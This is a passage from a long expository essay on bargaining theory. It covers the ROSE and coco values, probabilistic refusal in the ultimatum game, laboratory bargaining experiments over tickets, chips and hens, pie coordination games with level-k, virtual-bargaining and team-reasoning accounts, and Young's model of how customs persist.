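Diffractor admits that the ROSE value does not resist every threat. The button reduces Alice's income by the same amount whatever she does. A conditional threat punishes some responses more than others, and it can still benefit the player who makes it.

In Kalai and Kalai's original version, with 40 airport customers, Bob would make $50 by joining Alice at the beach and $40 at the airport. Suppose Alice gets a device that costs Bob $110 on any day he sells at the beach. When she has the initiative, the most he can make on his own falls from $50 to $40, so she can pay him $10 less. Averaged over who has the initiative, her ROSE value rises from $175 to $180. Under the coco value, the same device raises her income from $145 to $200. If the device cost Bob $1,000, she would still gain only $5 under the ROSE value.

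The protection may weaken if both players keep inventing conditional threats. Diffractor expects that the player with the initiative could eventually make every response except giving in painful for the other. The ROSE value would then approach the value of a coin toss that decides whether Alice or Bob wins outright.

A reader raised a different problem. Bob, a baker, has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. The bread is now worth nothing to him, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a living this way.

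The reply is that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he would not bake for less, so she would have to commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. This covers his costs on average but leaves him almost no profit. Kalai and Kalai give an equivalent example, in which one player can give up $1 to benefit the other by $3. Under the coco value, the second player pays the first $2, and each gains $1.

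The problem comes partly from describing the game so that only Bob has a choice. Suppose instead that Bob names the lowest price he will accept, Alice names the highest price she will pay, and there is no sale if his price is above hers. The ROSE value of this game gives each half the gain. If the bread costs $1 to make and is worth $3 to Alice, the price is $2.

But a price is also a conditional threat, since Alice must pay or go without the bread. A rule that resisted every conditional threat could therefore let the baker recover only his costs. Another reader makes a similar point about self-defence. Someone who prepares to defend their home makes theft worse for a burglar, and few people would want a bargaining rule to ignore that. To improve on the ROSE value, we would need to separate extortion from ordinary refusal, which may require a view about who owns what.

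When side payments are impossible, the ROSE value can also have several solutions. Diffractor converts the players' payoffs into an imaginary currency, using the slope of the frontier at the proposed solution as the exchange rate. If the frontier is curved, several points can each be the solution at their own exchange rate, and one of Diffractor's examples has three. Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining to choose between them, but has not proved that repeated rounds would lead to a single solution.

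The two-venue game has only one ROSE solution. In a bargaining game, a ROSE solution must be at least as good for both players as a fair coin toss that lets the winner choose the outcome. For the friends, this toss gives (3.5, 1.5), which is on the frontier, so they should toss a fair coin. Making an evening apart worse for either friend would not change this.

### Refusing some of the time

All these rules specify what the players should agree on, but a player may still face someone who demands more. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, discusses a simple case where a proposer suggests how to divide $10. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

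A responder who considers only the current offer should accept even $1, but a proposer who expects this has no reason to offer more. Under what Yudkowsky calls logical decision theory, the responder also considers that the proposer may have predicted the response before making the offer. According to *Ultimatum Game*, the offer can therefore depend on how the responder decides, so refusing a bad offer can be part of a sensible policy.

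A responder who refuses every unfair offer will lose deals with people who made an honest mistake. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes Yudkowsky's alternative, which is to refuse just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by asking for too much. Suppose the responder thinks 5 out of 10 is fair and the proposer claims 6. The responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so claiming 6 is no better than claiming 5. If the proposer claims 9, the responder should accept with a probability just under 5/9.

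If the other player would still get something after a refusal, the probability of accepting should depend only on his gains above that amount. Suppose Bob uses his button to demand a total of 150, and Alice thinks he should get 100. If she refuses, he presses the button and they both sell at the beach, where he makes 50. He is therefore demanding a gain of 100 when she thinks he should gain 50, so she should accept with a probability just under 1/2. Bob then expects slightly less than 100, so he has no reason to make the threat.

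This works only if Bob can predict Alice's policy or learns it from experience. If he makes the demand anyway, she gets 100 when she accepts and nothing when she refuses, which averages about 50, whereas paying him every time would get her 100. She accepts this loss so that people like Bob have less reason to threaten her.

The policy also wastes value when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. If the proposer sincerely believes that 6 out of 10 is fair and the responder believes that 5 is, they fail to agree about a sixth of the time. The proposer gets about 5 on average and the responder about 3.33, so they waste 1.67 of the 10. A larger disagreement wastes more, about 4.44 if the proposer sincerely claims 9.

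The hot-dog sellers could end up in this position just by following different rules. Suppose Bob has no button and believes in the coco value, while Alice believes in the ROSE value and makes a final offer of 25. If he refuses, they both sell at the beach, where she makes 100. She would gain 75 from the deal, but he thinks she should gain only 50, so he accepts with a probability just under 2/3. On average, he gets about 67 and she gets about 150. They lose a third of the 100 they could have gained by cooperating, even though each is honestly trying to be fair.

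*Cooperative Oracles* generalises the approach by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Players can then disagree about fairness without exploiting each other, but the method does not determine whose idea of fairness is right. If a player becomes less demanding after repeated refusals, others can exploit this by refusing more often. If neither player ever adjusts, they keep losing part of the gain, unless they can commit beforehand to a less wasteful way of handling such disagreements.

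## Lottery tickets with unequal prizes: what people treat as an equal share

Bob and Alice lost part of their possible gain because they followed different rules in good faith. Experiments in which people bargain openly for real money show which ideas of fairness they bring and how often those ideas conflict.

*Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) reports an early test of the axioms behind the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Thirty pairs of male students bargained face to face. The first ten pairs divided a dollar. The next ten did the same, except that player 1 could take no more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to player 1 and 1 cent to player 2. A pair that failed to agree got nothing from the bargain. The table gives the payments to players 1 and 2 in cents.

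| Condition | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | What all ten pairs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| 60-cent limit for player 1 | (50, 50) | (37.5, 62.5) | (50, 50) |
| Divide 60 chips | (60, 30) | (60, 30) | (40, 40) |

The way the players divided the chips contradicts scale invariance. If the units didn't matter, they would have taken 30 chips each, but every pair gave player 1 only 20 so that both earned the same.

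Nydegger and Owen read the result of the 60-cent condition as support for independence of irrelevant alternatives over monotonicity. But an even split is also consistent with monotonicity, since the limit made player 1's options worse and player 1 got no more than before. Monotonicity implies 37.5 cents for player 1 only when combined with scale invariance, which the pairs with chips violated. A habit of splitting the money equally explains all three results.

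### Tickets instead of money

The experiment measured payoffs in money, which could be misleading because 60 cents may be worth less than twice as much as 30 cents to a cautious player.

In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) avoided the problem by having people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player can win only their own prize, and the two prizes may differ. A player with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning and otherwise gets nothing. If the players don't agree in time, neither gets anything.

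Since the zero and unit of a payoff are arbitrary, we can give each player a payoff of 1 for winning their prize and 0 for winning nothing. A 40% chance of the prize is then worth 0.4, however cautious the player is or large the prize. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that adds up to 1 or less, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The game is therefore symmetric even if one prize is much larger than the other.

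The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 50 tickets. Changing a prize only rescales that player's payoffs, so it does not affect either prediction.

Suppose the prizes are $20 and $5. With 50 tickets each, the players have equal chances of winning, but their expected winnings are $10 and $2.50. Their expected winnings are equal, at $4 each, if the $20 player takes 20 tickets and the $5 player takes 80. Each player can defend the split that favors them as equal, the $20 player by pointing to chances and the $5 player by pointing to expected winnings. The second split lowers their total expected winnings from $12.50 to $8.

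### Who knows the prizes

In the 1979 experiment, students bargained anonymously through computer terminals and could exchange messages and proposals. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs, each player knew only their own. One game had prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, so the players' expected winnings were equal if the player with the smaller prize got 75 tickets and the other got 25. When players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets on average, a split of roughly 67 to 33. When players knew only their own prize, the player with the larger prize got 2.5 more tickets on average.

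These pairs also played games in which one player could take no more than 60 tickets. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives the other player 62.5 tickets, a gap of 25. When the players did not know each other's prizes, the average gap was under 3 tickets. This is better evidence against the solution than the dollar with a 60-cent limit, because a player's attitude to risk cannot explain the small gap.

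Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tested whose knowledge of the prizes matters. They used prizes of $20 and $5, and varied which players knew both and whether that was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In half the conditions, shared instructions told the players which of them would learn both prizes. In the other half, each player was told only that the other might or might not know both.

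The division depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. This makes sense because only that player has a reason to bring up equal money. If only the $20 player knows, they can make an even split of the tickets look fair by keeping quiet. Similarly, in the buyer–seller experiment *fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, buyers who valued an item highly made low offers to sellers who didn't know this, and the sellers accepted.

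Common knowledge mainly affected how often the players failed to agree. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the rates.

| Who knows both prizes | Failures with common knowledge | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The worst case, at 33%, occurs when the $5 player knows both prizes and the $20 player knows only their own, and doesn't know whether the $5 player has seen both. The $20 player then probably sees a demand for 70 or 80 tickets as greed.

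An informed $5 player who asks for more tickets therefore risks getting none. If uninformed pairs settle on 50 tickets each and fail to agree 8% of the time, each player averages 46 tickets. A $5 player who fails to agree 33% of the time needs about 69 tickets in each agreement to do as well. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that outcomes without common knowledge showed virtually no departure from equilibrium, so irrationality alone doesn't explain the effect of information.

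When both players know the prizes, the $5 player often gets more than half the tickets, even though self-interest alone seems to favour an even split. Suppose the $20 player insists on 50 tickets and the $5 player on 80. The $20 player would get 20 tickets by giving in, so holding out is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 60%. The $5 player would get 50 by giving in, so holding out is worthwhile only if that chance is below 37.5%. The $20 player can therefore accept a higher risk of failure and should be harder to move.

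### Equal numbers of what?

The $5 player apparently does better only when the players know what the prizes are worth in money, and having numbers to argue about isn't enough. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested in 1981 whether the advantage came just from having more arguments to use, in an experiment that Roth and Schoumaker describe. They stated the prizes in chips and, in one condition, told each player how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. The players could make every argument about chips that others had made about dollars. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, they still agreed on roughly equal numbers of tickets, whatever the sizes of the prizes in chips.

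Players treat equal numbers of chips as fair when chips are what they divide. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports 184 games in which players divided chips directly, and they failed to agree in only 7. In some games, player 1 gained two chips for every one that player 2 gave up. The Nash solution in these games gives them 75 and 37.5 chips, a difference of 37.5. When players knew only the value of their own chips, they took about 50 each, and the average difference was between 2 and 7.

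This changes how we should read the earlier result with hidden prizes. Those pairs agreed on 50 tickets each, as Nash predicted, but in that game equal tickets also meant equal payoffs. When the two differed, people equalised the number they could see.

When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other, their average agreement lay between 71% and 86% of the way from equal chips to equal money, depending on the game. Of the 41 agreements that wasted nothing, 37 fell on or between these two splits. Many pairs were apparently bargaining over which kind of equality to use. Nydegger and Owen's pairs, by contrast, all chose exactly equal money, and Roth and Malouf suggest that sitting face to face may explain the difference.

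People accepted unequal shares when an equal split would have wasted tickets. In one lottery game, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, with no trade-off between them. Seventeen of 19 pairs took (60, 30), and only one threw away half of player 1's tickets to reach (30, 30). This result fits both the Nash solution and the version of the egalitarian solution that maximises the smaller gain without wasting anything, so the game can't distinguish between them.

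### Chicken farms and the deal-me-out rule

In all these games, players who failed to agree got either nothing from the bargain or equal small prizes. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report a larger experiment with unequal fallbacks. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, and had each pair divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs the players sold for real money. Pairs had five minutes to chat and make proposals, and players changed partners after every round. The 12 situations varied in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player would keep without an agreement, and whether one player paid tax on high earnings.

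About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. In the one fully symmetric situation, about 90% of the pairs split the hens equally. Scale invariance failed again. Each extra egg per hen reduced its owner's share by about 16 hens, because the players adjusted the division to bring their earnings closer together.

The taxes tested the other two axioms. A tax that ruled out only deals the players would not have chosen anyway made little difference, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. When the tax ruled out equal earnings of 100 each, the taxed player earned about 11 less, as monotonicity requires, although one of the two direct comparisons in Paris showed no significant effect. The results therefore fit both axioms, but as with the 60-cent limit, people who aim for equal money will satisfy both without thinking about either.

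Navarro and Veszteg also compared the agreements with several complete rules. One of these, deal-me-out, divides the money equally unless that would leave someone with less than their fallback. In that case, the player with the better fallback gets exactly their fallback and the other gets the rest.

For example, suppose player 1's hens lay two eggs each and player 2's lay one. Without an agreement, player 1 keeps 90 hens and player 2 keeps 30, so they earn 180 and 30 eggs. Equal earnings would be 100 each, which is less than player 1 earns without an agreement. Under deal-me-out, player 1 therefore gets 180 and player 2 gets 60, twice what player 2 earns without an agreement.

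The table shows what each rule gives in this example and how well it fits the agreements in all 12 situations. The percentages overlap because the rules sometimes give the same answer.

| Rule | Earnings in the example | Agreements it matches exactly | Average distance from agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | (100, 100) | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | (180, 60) | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Egalitarian | (200, 50) | 24.4% | 15.2 |
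| Nash | (210, 45) | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (210, 45) | 12.7% | 17.3 |

Equal division matches the most agreements, but it is far from those it doesn't match. Deal-me-out matches almost as many and is closer to the rest. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do poorly on both measures, and some of the Nash solution's matches occur where it also gives equal earnings. Equal division and deal-me-out together account for only 48% of the agreements. A repeat with 84 new participants dividing tokens instead of hens gave similar results.

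Deal-me-out treats outside options much as the alternating-offers model does, but the model does not support the equal split of money that deal-me-out starts from. If neither outside option were good enough to matter, patient players in that model would share the hens equally, and the player with the better hens would earn twice as much as the other.

More surprisingly, some agreements left a player worse off than walking away. In the example with fallbacks of 180 and 30, only 48% of agreements gave both players at least their fallback. In this situation and a similar one with a tax, about 19% of agreements were for equal earnings, even though player 1 gave up 80 by accepting. The theories of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky rule out such agreements by assumption. Equal agreements were less common when the better-placed player had to give up more. When equality meant giving up 17% of that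 player's fallback, 32% of agreements were equal, and when it meant giving up 62%, none were.

Insisting on equality also caused many of the failures. In 64% of the pairs that didn't agree, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when offered more than that fallback. Both players then got less than they could have had.

### Money, payoffs and custom

These results are strong evidence against the Nash solution as a prediction when we apply it to money or tickets, but less clear evidence against it as a rule about payoffs. Tickets measure payoffs only if each player cares only about their own prize, and a player who minds earning less than the other has different payoffs.

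Suppose the $5 player resents a poor deal so much that 40 tickets are no better than failing to agree, and each ticket beyond 40 adds the same utility. If the $20 player still cares only about winning, the Nash product is proportional to (t − 40)(100 − t), where t is the number of tickets the $5 player gets. This peaks at t = 70, so the Nash solution predicts a split close to what informed pairs chose in 1979. Resentment would also explain why it matters whether the $5 player knows about the difference in prizes, since people can't resent a difference they don't know about.

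This defence is too flexible. If the point of indifference is r tickets instead of 40, the prediction is (100 + r)/2, so some level of resentment can explain any split from 50 to 100. The defence requires a measure of how much people mind inequality that doesn't rely on the number of tickets they accept.

Fixed feelings about money can't be the whole explanation either, because experience changes what people agree to. Roth and Schoumaker used prizes of $40 and $10 and secretly had subjects play their first 15 games against a computer. The computer's demands and concessions steered one group towards equal chances of winning and another towards 80 tickets for the $10 player. The subjects then played ten games against each other and could see how their opponents had recently fared. Groups with different expectations got different payoffs from the same game. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues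 (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, also conditioned subjects to use four different bargaining solutions and then studied how stable each one was.

A player can have good reason to follow such a practice. If the other player will refuse anything less than equal money, offering it may be better than failing to agree. That reason would be just as good if everyone had learned from the computer to expect something else. But if an experimenter can produce a practice in 15 games, people's adherence to it is weak evidence that it is fair. A $5 player who accepts 50 tickets without knowing the other prize doesn't show that equal chances are fair either, since that player might well object on learning that the other prize is $20.

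Equal amounts of money may also benefit people unequally. Nydegger and Owen point out that a dollar might mean more to a very poor person than a million dollars to a billionaire. Suppose the player with the $20 prize could not pay the rent and the player with the $5 prize was rich. Giving the rich player 80 of the 100 tickets would equalize their expected winnings, but it would be strange to call that equal treatment. Anonymous bargainers don't know each other's finances, so they compare what they can see, whether that is dollars, tickets or chips.

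## Pie games: choosing the same outcome without talking

The two players in a pie game can't communicate, unlike the students who divided lottery tickets, who could make offers until they agreed or ran out of time. Each player separately looks at a picture of a pie cut into three slices and marks one. Every slice shows an amount of money for each player. If both mark the same slice, they get those amounts. Otherwise they get nothing.

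Every slice is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get nothing. The two-venue game has the same structure, with two options instead of three.

### When labels stop working

People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested whether this still works when the players' interests differ in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They asked students at the University of Chicago to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the AT&T Building across the street. When each player would get $100 for meeting at either building, about 90% chose the Sears Tower. Two students picked at random would therefore meet 82% of the time.

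In another version, each building paid one player $100 and the other $101, so the players preferred different buildings by one dollar. Only about 60% then chose the Sears Tower, which means two students would meet about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. On average, each would earn about $48 less than if they always met at the tower.

The money in this game was imaginary, but the instructions in the *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* include a similar game for real money, in which players choose X or Y. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, report that people coordinated well in the X or Y game when the payoffs were equal, but no better than chance when they differed even slightly. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, because Parravano and Poulsen (2015),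 in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that higher stakes helped people coordinate on a label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

Crawford and colleagues suggest an explanation based on level-k reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. In Crawford's (2008) *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, a level-0 player acts on instinct, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Most people seem to reason at level 1 or 2, and level 0 exists mainly as an assumption about how others play.

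Suppose level-0 players choose the option that pays them most and use the label only to break ties. If the payoffs are equal, players at every level follow the label. If the payoffs differ, level-0 players choose their own favourite, level-1 players choose their partner's favourite, and level-2 players choose their own. Two players at the same level therefore choose different options. If a fraction a of people are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, a random pair matches with probability 2a(1 − a), which is never more than half.

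### Three slices

In Crawford and colleagues' pie games, two slices were the same colour and the third was different. The table lists this odd slice last and gives payoffs in dollars. The matching rates follow from the players' choices.

| Slices | Player 1s choosing the odd slice | Player 2s choosing the odd slice | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6), (6, 5), (5, 5) | 88% | 93% | 82% |
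| (5, 10), (10, 5), (5, 5) | 93% | 73% | 69% |
| (5, 6), (6, 5), (6, 5) | 32% | 46% | 31% |
| (5, 6), (6, 5), (7, 5) | 25% | 33% | 34% |

In the first two games, the odd slice is also the only equal one, and most people chose it even though another slice would have paid them more. In the last two, the odd slice is unequal, and pairs matched about as often as they would have by choosing at random.

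The third game shows how people can fail to choose the same slice without being greedy. The slice worth (5, 6) is the worst for player 1 and the best for player 2, yet 53% of the player 1s chose it and only 21% of the player 2s did. Level-1 players would behave like this, because each expects the other to choose the slice that the other likes best, and tries to match that choice.

### Imagining the negotiation

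Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed a different theory in 2014. In virtual bargaining, also called hypothetical bargaining, each player asks what the two would agree on if they could talk, and then plays their part. In the procedure described in *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas 2016), a player considers the possible agreements, discards any that either player could gain by breaking, and works out which of the rest real bargainers would choose. The player then acts on that agreement if they have reason to believe the other player is reasoning the same way.

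Misyak and Chater used the Nash product to approximate what bargainers would choose. In the two-venue game, this sends both friends to B.

Radzvilas argues that the Nash product is the wrong rule. Suppose the options are worth (10, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 10), and each player can secure 1 without an agreement. The product of the players' gains is 9 for every option, so the rule does not favor (4, 4), although it seems the natural compromise. A player offered only 2 could threaten to break off the talks, and would lose just 1 by doing so.

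The rule also predicts people's choices badly. In the first of Crawford and colleagues' games, it favours the two unequal slices, but about 90% of people chose the equal one. They may have done so to be sure of matching, because they couldn't tell which unequal slice to aim for. That doesn't explain the last game, where the Nash product selects (7, 5) alone and only 29% of people chose it.

Radzvilas's alternative is meant to equalise what the players give up. The ordinal version uses only each player's ranking of the equilibria. For each equilibrium, we count how many others each player would prefer. We then discard any equilibrium for which another has a lower count for both players, and choose the remaining one where the two counts are closest.

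Suppose the equilibria are worth (100, 3), (60, 5), (40, 9) and (20, 1) to the two players. For each equilibrium, we count how many others each player prefers to it. The counts are 0 and 2 for the first, 1 and 1 for the second, 2 and 0 for the third, and 3 and 3 for the fourth. We discard the fourth and choose (60, 5), where each player gives up one preferred option.

Rankings alone can give strange results. If the equilibria are worth (100, 98), (2, 99) and (1, 100), the ordinal version selects (2, 99), which costs player 1 almost everything to gain player 2 a single unit. The cardinal version therefore takes account of how much each player loses. It has four steps:

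1. Find each player's best equilibrium payoff and a reference payoff. Radzvilas uses the worst payoff that could result from reasonable play, which is 0 in a pie game.
2. For each equilibrium, calculate what fraction of the distance from the reference payoff to the best payoff each player gets.
3. Discard any equilibrium if another is better for both players.
4. Choose the remaining equilibrium where the two fractions are closest.

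In the example, (100, 98) gives the players 100% and 98% of their best payoffs, so the cardinal version selects it. Changing the units of a player's payoffs doesn't affect these fractions. The rule is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it also works when no available outcome gives the players equal fractions. In the two-venue game, the friends' fractions are closer together at B than at S, so the cardinal version selects B. The ordinal version leaves a tie, because at each venue one friend gives up one preferred option.

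Now consider the last of Crawford and colleagues' pie games, where player 1 can get at most $7 and player 2 at most $6.

| Slice | Player 1's fraction | Player 2's fraction | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 71% | 100% | 29 |
| (6, 5) | 86% | 83% | 2 |
| (7, 5) | 100% | 83% | 17 |

The rule selects (6, 5), even though (7, 5) would give player 1 another dollar at no cost to player 2. The third step doesn't remove (6, 5), because (7, 5) is better for only one player. About 32% of people chose (6, 5), as we would expect if they had chosen at random.

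### Thinking as a team

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed another theory, team reasoning, in which players ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. Each player finds the plan that is best for the pair and carries out their part. Suppose two slices are worth (10, 10) and a third is worth (9, 9). If the players can't tell the first two apart and each picks one of them, they match only half the time and average 5 each. A team reasoner therefore chooses (9, 9).

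Virtual bargainers each look after their own interests, whereas team reasoners need a shared way of ranking outcomes for the pair. Faillo and colleagues assume that this ranking treats the players alike and never favours inequality for its own sake. These assumptions are enough to predict what team reasoners choose in their games, but not in the two-venue game, where a team that wants the greatest total payoff goes to B and one that gives enough priority to the worse-off player goes to S.

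The next table compares the three theories. The first four games come from an experiment that Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden reported in 2013, and Radzvilas reviews the results. The fifth comes from a 2016 experiment by Bett and colleagues, which Faillo and colleagues describe, and the sixth is the pie game worked through above. "Odd" means the slice listed last, and "others" means either of the first two.

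| Slices | Chose odd | Radzvilas | Team reasoning | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10), (10, 9), (9, 9) | 74% | Odd | Odd | Others |
| (9, 11), (11, 9), (10, 10) | 86% | Odd | Odd | Others |
| (10, 10), (10, 10), (9, 9) | 18% | Others | Odd | Others |
| (10, 10), (10, 10), (11, 9) | 30% | Others | Odd | Odd or others |
| (6, 7), (7, 6), (5, 5) | 78% | Others | Odd | Others |
| (5, 6), (6, 5), (7, 5) | 29% | (6, 5) | Odd | Odd or (5, 6) |

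None of the theories fits every game. Level-k reasoning can't explain why people choose an equal slice that is nobody's favourite. Team reasoning correctly predicts this but fails when the other two slices are equal and better for both players.

Radzvilas's rule does well in the first three games but not in the fifth. It discards (5, 5) because both players would do better at either of the other slices, but 78% of people chose that slice. Radzvilas suggests that when bargainers face a tie, they may prefer a slightly worse outcome that is unique and therefore easier to match on. This would explain the fifth game, but it would also lead people to choose (9, 9) in the third, where only 18% did.

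He considers his rule a reasonably good predictor in 10 of the 11 games from the 2013 experiment and in 4 of Crawford and colleagues' 5. This count is generous, because the rule often leaves a tie. It selects a single slice in 7 of the 11 games, and that slice was the most popular each time, with 52% to 99% of choices. In Crawford and colleagues' games, it selects a single slice three times and is right twice. When the rule leaves a tie, it may describe what people want, but it doesn't give them a way to choose the same slice.

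Faillo and colleagues used 18 games to test what makes team reasoning more likely. They gave every option the same colour and varied the options' positions between groups. They found that people are more likely to reason as a team when the best plan for the pair leads to more equal payoffs than the other options do, and less likely when each of the other options, taken separately, would be better for both. Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains coordination, because different games lead people to reason in different ways.

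### Imagining different negotiations

Real bargainers who start with different rules learn from each other's offers that their rules differ, and can still compromise. Players who only imagine bargaining see no offers, so they can't learn this before they choose. In the last pie game, if player 1 uses the Nash product and player 2 uses Radzvilas's rule, she chooses (7, 5), he chooses (6, 5), and they get nothing.

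Players who share a rule can still choose different slices if they expect different consequences of failing to agree. Suppose both use the Nash solution when the slices are worth (5, 6), (6, 5) and (5, 5). Radzvilas shows that if they expect to randomise between the first and third slices after failing to agree, the solution is (5, 6). If they expect to randomise between the second and third, it is (6, 5). The game doesn't determine which of these they should expect.

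The players also need to know each other's payoffs, which the amounts on the slices may not fully show. Player 2 might be indifferent between (6, 5) and (7, 5), or might resent the larger gap at (7, 5). In open bargaining he could say so, but here player 1 has to guess. The ordinal version requires less information because it uses only rankings, but resentment can change those too.

In his thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), Radzvilas accepts that neither virtual bargaining nor team reasoning definitively explains how people coordinate. Both explain how a certain kind of player identifies an outcome that is good for both sides, but that player still needs a reason to expect the other player to do the same.

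A defender can reply that people don't need an exact theory of bargaining in a game this small. When the slices are worth (9, 11), (11, 9) and (10, 10), the Nash product, equal gains, Radzvilas's rule and team reasoning all select (10, 10), so the players can match without knowing which of these the other uses. They would also match if both had a crude habit of choosing the only equal slice.

Once enough people have such a habit, following it is in each player's interest. In the game with slices worth (5, 6), (6, 5) and (5, 5), a player 1 who faced the player 2s in the experiment would average $4.65 by choosing the equal slice and $0.35 by choosing (5, 6). She would get nothing by choosing her favourite, (6, 5), because no player 2 chose it. In the game with (7, 5), people's choices were so scattered that each player would have done best by choosing their own favourite, although no pair would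 have matched if everyone had done so.

But the habit that comes to mind may depend on what people have just been doing. Faillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Bardsley and others in which four options were worth (10, 10) and one was worth (9, 9). In Amsterdam, large majorities chose (9, 9), but in Nottingham people chose all five options about equally often. The Amsterdam group had also played games in which one label differed from the rest, and the researchers speculate that they had learned from these to look for the odd one out.

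The reply is also less convincing for the two-venue game. In most of these pie games, two slices are mirror images or identical, so the third stands out even to someone who doesn't care about equality. Neither venue stands out this way. If the payoffs are in dollars, friends in the habit of choosing equal amounts would both go to S, which would cost player 1 $3, but if the units are arbitrary, the habit gives them no reason to choose either venue.

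## Contracts in a large population: which custom lasts

Once most people in a town go to the same venue, a newcomer has good reason to go there too, whether or not the custom is fair. But some customs are easier to upset than others. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, modelled how one custom replaces another and worked out which would prevail in the long run.

### How errors overturn a custom

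Suppose a town has 100 people in player 1's position and 100 in player 2's. Every evening, each person is paired at random with someone from the other class to play the two-venue game. In Young's model, people expect the other class to behave as it did the evening before. They usually repeat their own last choice or go to the venue with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally someone makes an error and chooses at random.

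If everyone goes to B, that custom lasts until enough people err at once. Suppose a fraction q of the first class goes to S by mistake. People in the second class then expect 1 − q from B and 2q from S, so they switch to S once q exceeds 1/3, and the first class follows them. Errors in the second class could also end the custom, but only if more than 5/7 of that class went to S. Custom S is easier to upset, because the first class abandons it once more than 2/7 of the second class goes to B by mistake.

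Overturning B therefore takes 34 errors, and overturning S takes 29. If each person goes to the wrong venue one evening in ten, at least 29 errors among 100 people are over a thousand times as likely as at least 34. The town will spend far more time at B than at S, and as errors become rarer, the share of time at B approaches 100%. Young calls a custom with this property stochastically stable.

With these numbers, the long run is very long, because 29 errors would coincide only about once in ten million evenings, or nearly 30,000 years. Customs change sooner if the classes are small, or if people hear about only a few of the previous evening's meetings, because a few errors can then mislead many people.

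When there are only two customs and players who mismatch get nothing, the custom that lasts is always the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the two-venue game, that equilibrium is B.

### More than two customs

Young also considers who controls property in a marriage. Sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the spouse 1, and joint ownership gives each of them 3. If the custom is that husbands own everything, wives abandon it once more than 1/6 of husbands propose that wives own everything, or more than 1/4 propose joint ownership. Spouses abandon joint ownership only when more than 3/8 of one sex proposes that the other own everything.

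For each custom, Young adds up the smallest fractions that must err for society to reach it from the other two. For joint ownership the total is 1/6 + 1/4, or 10/24, because society can pass from one form of sole ownership to the other on the way. For either form of sole ownership it is 1/6 + 3/8, or 13/24. Joint ownership has the lower total, so it prevails. It would still prevail if managing property together reduced each spouse's payoff from 3 to 2.3, even though the couple's combined payoff would then be lower than under sole ownership.

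Extreme customs are fragile because one class has a lot to gain from a change. A class that gets a fraction w of its best possible payoff will switch to its favourite custom once more than w/(1 + w) of the other class has switched to it by mistake. The second class gets half of its best payoff at B, so its threshold is 1/3. The first class gets two fifths of its best payoff at S, so its threshold is 2/7. A custom is therefore hard to overturn when the smaller of the two classes' fractions is large.

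The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes the smaller of the two classes' fractions of their best payoff. If the town could adopt any weighted coin as its custom, a 6/11 chance of B would give both classes 8/11 of their best payoff. Overturning that custom would take errors by 8/19 of a class, or about 42%, more than for any other coin. *Conventional Contracts* (Young 1998) shows that the process selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when the possible contracts fill a whole feasible set, including contracts that waste payoff. With fewer contracts the match is only approximate, because the result also depends on which other customs society can pass through.

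### When asking for too little still pays

Young's 1993 model leads to the Nash solution instead. In it, people play Nash's demand game, where they get what they demand if their demands are compatible, even if something is left over.

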